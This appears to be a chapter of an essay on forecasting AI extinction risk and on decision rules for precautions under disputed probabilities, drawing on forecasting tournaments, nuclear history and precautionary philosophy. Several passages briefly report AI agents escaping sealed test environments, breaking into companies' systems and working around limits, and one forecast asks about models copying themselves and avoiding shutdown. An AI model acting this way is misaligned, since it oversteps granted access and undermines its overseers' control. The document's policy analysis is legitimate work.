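### Looking for a question that would settle it

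Karger and his colleagues then ran a smaller experiment with 22 people, half of whom they expected to be worried and half sceptical. The worried group put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 25 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.1 percent. Participants spent 50 to 100 hours on the subject but barely converged, even though Karger thinks they largely came to understand each other's arguments.

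The organisers also looked for events before 2030 that would bring the groups' estimates closer, by asking each side how far it would change its estimate if a given event happened. Even the best question would be expected to narrow the 25-point gap by only about one percentage point.

One question that mattered to both sides was whether an independent body such as METR would conclude that the best AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics gave this about a 1 percent chance, but said it would raise their estimate of the chance of extinction tenfold, to 1 percent. The incidents of 2026 are relevant because agents got out of sealed test environments and used other people's systems, but that is well short of surviving a determined effort to shut them down.

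The two groups were closer on other questions. Both thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The worried group saw a 40 percent chance that AI would cause extinction, the death of half of humanity or another terrible outcome within the next thousand years, and the sceptics saw a 30 percent chance. Many sceptics seem to have accepted that AI could cause a disaster but doubted that it would happen soon.

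### The forecasts of 2026

The institute has also run a regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters since the summer of 2025. One of its reports, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, says recent test results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress, the same mistake that the 38 answers exposed.

In June 2026 the institute published new forecasts in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. To count as AGI, an AI would have to beat nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming AGI arrives by 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. In 2022 superforecasters had been more doubtful than experts, giving AGI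 by 2030 a 1 percent chance when experts gave it 9 percent. The two surveys defined AGI differently, so the apparent reversal may not be real.

Someone could treat the forecasters' own errors as a reference class. If experts have repeatedly underestimated AI since 2022, a forecaster should raise their next estimate. But McCluskey's sceptical colleagues were thinking of a longer record, in which people exaggerated the near future of AI for most of 75 years. The recent record seems more relevant because it concerns the methods that produced today's systems. However, it covers errors about what AI can do, which aren't direct evidence about whether people will keep control of it.

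### Thirty-seven trends

Forecasts that extend a trend fail when the trend breaks, so it would help to know how often that happens. Around 2020 the research group AI Impacts studied 37 measures of technological progress, such as the length of bridges and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. For each new record, the researchers calculated how many years of progress it represented at the earlier rate. They found ten events that clearly amounted to more than a century of progress at once, and 53 smaller or less certain jumps.

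One of the ten was the atomic bomb. Explosives had improved slowly for centuries, and then the first nuclear weapons released thousands of times as much energy for their weight, an increase that would have taken about seven thousand years at the earlier rate. The choice of measure matters, because AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar, though the evidence for this was weak.

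Large jumps are therefore uncommon, but too frequent for a forecaster to ignore. If, for illustration, the average trend ran for 200 years, the ten jumps would be spread over 7,400 years of progress, and any one trend would have about a 3 percent chance of a jump in twenty years. Someone following twenty independent trends would have about a 40 percent chance of seeing at least one jump in the same period. The true rate for technology in general is probably lower, because AI Impacts chose some of the trends after people had suggested them as likely to contain a jump.

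A count like this cannot predict when a jump will come. In 1938 nothing in the history of explosives pointed to a weapon like the atomic bomb. After the discovery of fission that year, physicists soon saw that one might be possible, because they understood how a chain reaction would work. Not all jumps can be foreseen this way. No accepted theory had predicted the superconductors of the late 1980s, which worked at far higher temperatures than earlier ones.

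### The bomb as a precedent

Writers on AI policy also often draw lessons from nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so. The similarities they cite include the scale of the possible harm, the mixture of civilian and military uses, and rivalry between great powers. Critics reply that AI is software with uses throughout the economy, that private companies lead its development, and that no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about the danger.

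Nobody can rerun the history of nuclear weapons with one detail changed, and the records are incomplete because much of what mattered was secret. Scholars therefore draw different lessons from the same events, for example about whether scientists should keep dangerous research secret. One author found that the physicist Leo Szilard's attempts at secrecy before the war had limited or ambiguous success. Another concluded from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that secrecy would gain AI developers little time. A third work argued that secrecy can damage trust and good decision making.

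The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority, but the Soviet Union rejected it. Scholars blame rising tension between the powers, fears for national sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. One work stresses that Soviet leaders saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance, and advises against AI agreements that would lock in one country's lead. This advice is sensible, but a fairer plan might also have failed, and we can't tell from a single refusal which cause was decisive or how likely a similar agreement on AI would be to fail.

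Hatz argues that the analogy between nuclear weapons and AI can be useful even if the two technologies aren't very similar, for example as a source of concepts. Nuclear strategists developed the theory of mutual assured destruction, in which neither side attacks because both would be destroyed. Some AI researchers have adapted this into a proposal in which rival states deter each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. Nuclear history can't show whether such threats would work, because that depends on facts about data centres and governments, but the older theory helps people state the question precisely.

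The history also shows that governments have seriously considered radical measures. Between 1944 and 1951, officials discussed handing atomic weapons, the most powerful on earth, to an international body. As with Cortés, a single case is enough here to challenge the claim that a similar proposal for AI is unthinkable.

Hatz's third use of analogies, to warn about what won't work, needs more care. Several writers argue against copying the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear material, partly because software is much harder to monitor than uranium. Others propose controlling the advanced chips that train AI models, as governments control uranium. But chips are harder for inspectors to detect because they aren't radioactive, and once someone has released a trained model, others can copy it. People making these arguments use the nuclear case to decide what to check, then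 rely on their knowledge of AI to reach conclusions.

The review can't show how often the nuclear comparison is useless, because Hatz left out works that discussed it without making recommendations for AI. Early studies tended to look at the 1940s, when scientists worried about a weapon that did not yet exist. As AI has developed, studies have turned to treaties, inspections and the safety rules for power stations. Hatz suggests that the most relevant part of nuclear history may change faster than researchers can finish studying it.

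## Deciding on prevention when the probability is disputed

Governments and companies have to decide on precautions now, while forecasters still disagree widely about the risk from AI. Some precautions are worth taking on almost any estimate of the risk, but others are worth taking only on high ones.

The usual way to tell them apart is the expected-loss rule. A precaution is worth its cost if

cost < loss × reduction in probability

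where the loss is the harm that the disaster would do. The students who judged the Duluth drawbridge applied a simple version of this rule, in which the operator would prevent every flood.

Suppose a measure would remove a tenth of the risk that AI causes human extinction. Freitas-Groff's reference classes put this risk between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. At 1 in 10,000, the measure lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, so it is worth up to 0.001 percent of the loss. At 1 in 6, it lowers the probability by 1 in 60 and is worth up to about 1.7 percent of the loss.

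Suppose extinction counts as a loss of $1,000 trillion, or roughly nine years of world output. The measure is then worth $10 billion at the low probability and almost $17 trillion at the high one. A testing programme that costs $1 billion would be worth adopting at either probability, but a set of restrictions that costs $1 trillion in lost growth would be worth adopting only if the risk is above 1 percent. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the risk at 3 percent and the median superforecaster at 0.38 percent, so the expert should favour the restrictions and the superforecaster should oppose them, even if they agree about everything else.

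In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) recommends a similar method called breakeven analysis. In one of his examples, a regulation costs $100 million and has benefits between $150 million and $5 billion. The government should go ahead, even if nobody can say which part of the range is most likely. But the method can't be used to decide when the cost falls inside the range, as it does for the trillion-dollar restrictions.

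People dispute the other two numbers in the rule as well. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can reliably quantify the benefits we would lose by restricting AI, and that some restrictions might make a catastrophe more likely. The measure that is assumed to remove a tenth of the risk could instead add to it. The size of the loss from a catastrophe depends partly on moral views. Some people count everyone who would never be born, which makes the loss so large that the rule would justify almost any measure with a chance of helping.

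### A committee in one head

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they can't. Many economists have rejected the distinction. Milton Friedman thought we could treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event, because their choices imply one. Sunstein replies that one could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and mysterious noises, but that this wouldn't show that the dogs know the odds.

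One response to the problem is to treat every possibility as equally likely, but Sunstein considers this arbitrary. The result also depends on how one lists the possibilities. Extinction gets a probability of one half if the list is extinction and survival, but only a third if survival is split into survival with and without control of AI.

Another response is to use a range of probabilities instead of a single number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares one person's beliefs, held in this way, to a committee in which each member has a definite estimate. The philosopher Isaac Levi, quoted in the encyclopedia's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, thought that someone with a perfectly clear view of the evidence might still find a definite number "unwarranted and arbitrary".

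Suppose the committee must still choose among three options, even though its members' estimates of the risk range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. In the table, the expected total is the option's cost plus the expected loss from the remaining risk, both as a percentage of the loss from extinction.

| Option | Cost | Risk removed | Expected total at 1 in 10,000 | Expected total at 1 in 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
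| Do nothing | 0 | none | 0.01 | 16.7 |
| Moderate rules | 1.5 | a tenth | 1.5 | 16.5 |
| Strict rules | 4 | half | 4.0 | 12.3 |

*Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares several decision rules, of which the most permissive is maximality. The forum post *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules* explains that under maximality, you prefer one option to another only if it has the higher expected value on every estimate in your set, and you may choose any option unless you prefer another to it. All three options pass, because none is worse than another on every estimate.

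A stricter criterion, E-admissibility, requires an option to be best on at least one member's estimate. This excludes the moderate rules, because doing nothing is best on any estimate below 8 percent and strict rules are best on any higher one. A third criterion, Γ-maximin, ranks options by their worst expected result across the committee's estimates, which here means acting on the estimate of 1 in 6 and choosing strict rules. Γ-maximax uses the best expected result instead, which leads to doing nothing.

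So the rules that settle on a single option here do so by adopting one end of the probability range, which assumes an answer to the question the two sides were disputing. Bradley, who defends imprecise probabilities in a doctoral thesis and applies them to climate decisions, also reaches largely negative conclusions. But the exercise does show that a compromise can fail to be the best policy on either side's estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor warn of this in AI policy. Keeping powerful AI in a few hands might help to contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate power, which they consider the greater danger. Making AI widely available would spread power but might make a superintelligence harder to contain. A government that did a little of each might protect people poorly against both dangers.

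### Preparing for the worst case

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst case is least bad, regardless of probabilities. Sunstein takes an example from a 2006 paper by the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Someone who picks option A either receives $100 or is shot, and someone who picks option B receives either $50 or a slap on the wrist. A person who knows nothing about the odds would be wise to choose B.

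In other cases the rule is much less sensible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes a choice between an option that yields 7 or 6 and one that yields 15 or 5. Maximin favours the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Gardiner therefore borrows three conditions from the philosopher John Rawls and adds a fourth:

- nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes;
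- the people choosing care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees;
- the other options could end in a way they can't accept;
- the threats are realistic.

Gardiner illustrates his rule with the everyday example of buying insurance. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes that the rule matches our intuitions about precaution, and argues that a few practices from navigation match them better.

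Sunstein worries most about the condition on gains. A society should obviously remove a possible catastrophe if it gives up almost nothing by doing so, but few real cases are like that. Removing the worst case from AI would also sacrifice extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth. His earlier article *Maximin* calls such gains possible "miracles", the opposite of the worst case. He also imagines a society facing up to a thousand potentially catastrophic hazards. If it spends heavily to remove even one, it may have nothing left for dangers that are merely very bad but 90 percent likely.

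He would still use maximin when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the possible gains are similar, and choosing caution doesn't mean giving up too much. People can often judge whether these conditions hold without knowing probabilities, because they depend on how good or bad the outcomes are. He concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when a real catastrophe is possible, its probability is unknown, and waiting would be imprudent. His examples include AI.

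People disagree about whether AI meets these conditions. Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases won't agree that we lose little by stopping it. It is also unclear which option has the better worst case. A world that gives up advanced AI could still suffer an engineered plague that AI might have helped to stop. If both options could end in extinction, maximin gives no reason to prefer either one.

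In the encyclopedia's example, a lake seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate might save it but would poison some of the animals that drink there. The death of the lake counts as −12 and the poisoning as −5. The worst case with treatment is that the lake dies anyway, for a total of −17, while the worst case without treatment is −12, so maximin favours leaving the lake alone. A related rule, minimax regret, compares each result with the best one available in the same circumstances and picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. Treating the lake needlessly or in vain falls short by 5, but failing to treat a lake that could have been saved falls short by 7, so this rule favours treatment. Philosophers disagree about whether treating the lake or leaving it alone is the cautious choice.

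People can also give extra weight to the worst case even when they are sure of the odds. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes pessimism about unknown probabilities from a general reluctance to run risks. Homeowners show this reluctance when they pay more for fire insurance than they can expect to get back. For the same reason, a person who fully accepted the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent could support a precaution that narrowly fails the expected-loss rule.

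### Keeping options open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that delaying an irreversible step can be better than taking it now, even for someone who doesn't mind risk. Suppose a dam has an even chance of bringing a net gain of $40 million or a net loss of $20 million, depending on what its reservoir would destroy. Building it now is worth $10 million on average. A year's study would show which outcome to expect, but the delay would cost $5 million in lost electricity if the dam is built. The study has an even chance of leading to a dam worth $35 million or to no dam and no loss, so waiting is worth $17.5 million on average. If the builders could remove the dam and restore the valley at no cost, they would have no reason to wait.

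Losing control of AI might be irreversible, whereas a government can usually lift a restriction. This is a good argument for delay, but only if people learn something during the delay. Researchers could test the fear about recombinant DNA within a few years, but for AI, some of the most useful evidence might come only from building more capable systems. Karger and his colleagues also found no question answerable by 2030 that was likely to narrow the dispute much.

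Delay can also have permanent effects. Patients may die while a treatment is on hold, and a rival country that gets ahead may stay ahead. Sunstein notes that a regulator who lacks the information to act usually also lacks the information to estimate the harm from waiting.

A government can keep its options open by preparing for a pause without starting one. It could find out where the largest AI systems run, make sure that operators can shut them down, and settle in advance who has the authority to order a shutdown. These preparations would cost far less than a halt, and without them a later government might no longer be able to impose one.

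### How little evidence a warning needs

In June 2023 a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about AI doomsday and deal with the harms AI was already doing. The philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, replied that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms because sending home someone who is having a heart attack is so much worse. Criminal courts require more proof from the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is so bad. Price thinks people who would dismiss a risk of extinction should likewise carry the heavier burden of proof.

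His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers at the company Thiokol warned that the seals in its booster rockets could fail in cold weather. A NASA manager asked whether they wanted him to wait until April to launch, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. The shuttle launched, and all seven people on board died. NASA's management had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing a shuttle on any launch, while its engineers put the chance at about 1 in 100.

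Price suggests the risk of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on the risk we should accept from AI that could threaten our species. This seems too strict as a test of whether to build AI, because almost nobody's estimate of the risk would pass it. The superforecasters' estimate is 38,000 times higher than the limit, and even an estimate of 1 in 10,000 is a thousand times too high. Price also doesn't allow for the possibility that going without AI has its own risks.

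The argument is much more convincing when used to decide whether to investigate. A sceptic would have to be nearly certain of the case against the risk to dismiss it without investigating, and Ord and colleagues' work on flawed arguments suggests that such certainty is rarely justified. An investigation also costs little compared with a ban, so it can be worthwhile even if it will probably find nothing.

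Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on people who want to restrict others' freedom. Their demand mostly concerns whether to impose restrictions, while Price's mostly concerns whether to investigate a risk, so the two conflict less than they seem to. A doctor, similarly, needs little evidence to order a blood test and much more to amputate a leg. The two demands still conflict over what to do if an investigation doesn't settle the matter.

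The editors of *Nature* could fairly reply that attention is limited, so work on extinction takes time away from present harms. Price accepts this and wants the same community to study both. The incidents of 2026 support him to some extent, because agents that break into real companies are both a present problem and evidence about the longer-term one.

### Pascal's mugging

If a large enough disaster justifies action at any probability, anyone can demand action by imagining one. In a 2009 dialogue by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal to hand over his wallet anyway and promises to bring back far more the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him. But however small a probability Pascal gives to the promise, the mugger can name a reward so large that paying has the higher expected value. The same argument works if the mugger threatens a harm instead of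 promising a reward. Since the rule would require Pascal to pay, it can't be right as it stands.

Narayanan and Kapoor raise a similar objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, comparing some arguments about AI to Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that even a tiny chance of an eternity in heaven or hell makes it rational to believe in God. By the same reasoning, if extinction is bad enough, preventing it should always be everyone's first priority, however weak the evidence.

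The usual reply is that the probabilities in the AI debate are nowhere near small enough. Price says so, and *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* argues that nobody should dismiss a risk because it is only 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. The post doesn't settle which probabilities are small enough to ignore, but suggests that 1 in 10 billion probably is. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* justifies a cutoff on the practical ground that people with some training can reason sensibly about chances of 1 in 10,000 but mostly confuse themselves at 1 in a billion.

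This reply works only if the estimates deserve some trust. Narayanan and Kapoor think the estimates are guesses, and a mugger could also claim that his threat has a 1 percent chance of being real. Writers on precaution therefore consider the evidence for a threat as well as its estimated probability. According to Hopster, they all seem to agree that the threat must be a realistic possibility. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the bioethicist David Resnik asks for scientific grounds, such as a precedent, an analogy or a good explanation of how the harm would come about.

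Pascal's mugger offers only his word, and there is no more reason to believe him than to believe a second stranger who promises the same reward to people who refuse to pay the first. The case for AI risk has better evidence, since researchers have watched agents ignore limits and work around obstacles. But this evidence supports only one part of the mechanism, and it doesn't justify giving unlimited weight to the rest.

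Someone choosing a career may have a smaller chance of preventing a disaster than a government does. If the risk is 1 percent and one researcher's work removes a millionth of it, that person has a 1 in 100 million chance of preventing the disaster. A chance that small doesn't by itself make the argument for the work Pascalian. A single vote is also very unlikely to decide a national election, and people don't generally conclude that elections don't matter. A government choosing whether to fund ten thousand researchers can consider their combined effect.

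### Resilience or restriction

People who are nearly sure that superintelligent AI would kill everyone can easily apply the expected-loss rule. If the risk is 90 percent and a worldwide halt would remove half of it, the halt is worth almost half of everything at stake. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore call for an international agreement to stop anyone from building such a system.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to build resilience instead, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from harm. They oppose what they call nonproliferation, such as requiring licences to build powerful models or banning their open release. They expect it to fail because the methods are widely known and training keeps getting cheaper. They also think it would create new dangers. In the 2000s, many computer worms spread easily because so many people used Microsoft Windows, and a world that relied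 on two or three AI models could have the same weakness. If only a few companies could build advanced models, only their employees would have the access needed to study the risks properly.

This supports Sunstein's more general complaint, in *The Paralyzing Principle*, that a rule against all risks would forbid every option, including doing nothing. The best answer is to count the risks of prevention along with the others. If licensing lowers the risk of losing control by one percentage point but raises the risk of an equally bad disaster by two, it fails the expected-loss rule. But nobody has reliable figures for the second risk either, so the argument from single points of failure is not enough to show that licensing would do more harm than good.

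In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan say a policy needs an especially good public justification if it restricts people because of harm that hasn't happened yet, burdens companies for what criminals might do with their products, or bypasses the normal process of making laws. They regard government tests before a model's release as a mild intervention and export controls on chips as a modest one. They cite encryption as a historical warning. The American government tried to restrict it because criminals could use it, and even investigated a programmer under an arms export law. The courts and later administrations undid most of these restrictions, and online banking now depends on encryption.

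The demand for justification is reasonable, and the government could meet it without proving a particular probability. It could show that a law would be worth its cost at any risk above 1 in 1,000, and then explain why it can't rule out a risk that high. In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus defends using probabilities in policy alongside scenarios and other tools, partly because probabilities let people check later who was right.

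Resilience also protects better against some dangers than others. Secure hospital computers and checks on orders for synthetic DNA are useful whoever the attacker is. But Narayanan and Kapoor admit that some of the measures they favour, such as encouraging open models, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend pursuing these measures cautiously and being ready to change course.

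### Measures that several camps accept

People can agree on a policy without agreeing on the analogy behind it. The LessWrong essay *AI is not normal technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with past technologies but suggests that their policy conclusions may be correct, for nearly the opposite reason. It argues that because AI is not normal, the West can't safely slow work on its defences while its adversaries improve their means of attack.

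Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk is negligible. A reader of their 2024 essay added that the policies should also help if the risk is high. Several measures seem to pass both tests:

- requiring AI companies to disclose how they test their systems and what they find;
- independent audits;
- legal protection for employees who report dangers and for outsiders who test models for flaws;
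- compulsory reports of serious incidents;
- early warning systems, and more research on how AI fails.

Kapoor and Narayanan say that people who call AI normal and people who call it abnormal already agree on transparency, auditing and protection for safety research. Most of these measures don't restrict anyone's use of AI, and they give both sides better evidence. In the summer of 2026, for example, Anthropic discovered break-ins by its own models only when it searched its records after OpenAI's disclosure.

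Agreement has not been enough to get these measures adopted. Kapoor and Narayanan complained in 2026 that the American government had taken no concrete action even on the points that both camps accept. They blame a political system in which too many people can block a decision. Voters' tendency to reward relief more than preparation probably makes adoption harder too.

These measures may also be too weak if the risk is high, because an audit can reveal a dangerous system without stopping anyone from using it. People who disagree about stricter rules could still agree in advance on what evidence would justify them. The sceptics in Karger's smaller experiment, for example, said that proof that AI models can survive on their own would raise their estimate to 1 percent. At 1 percent, the benefit of the restrictions that cost $1 trillion and remove a tenth of the risk would equal their cost.
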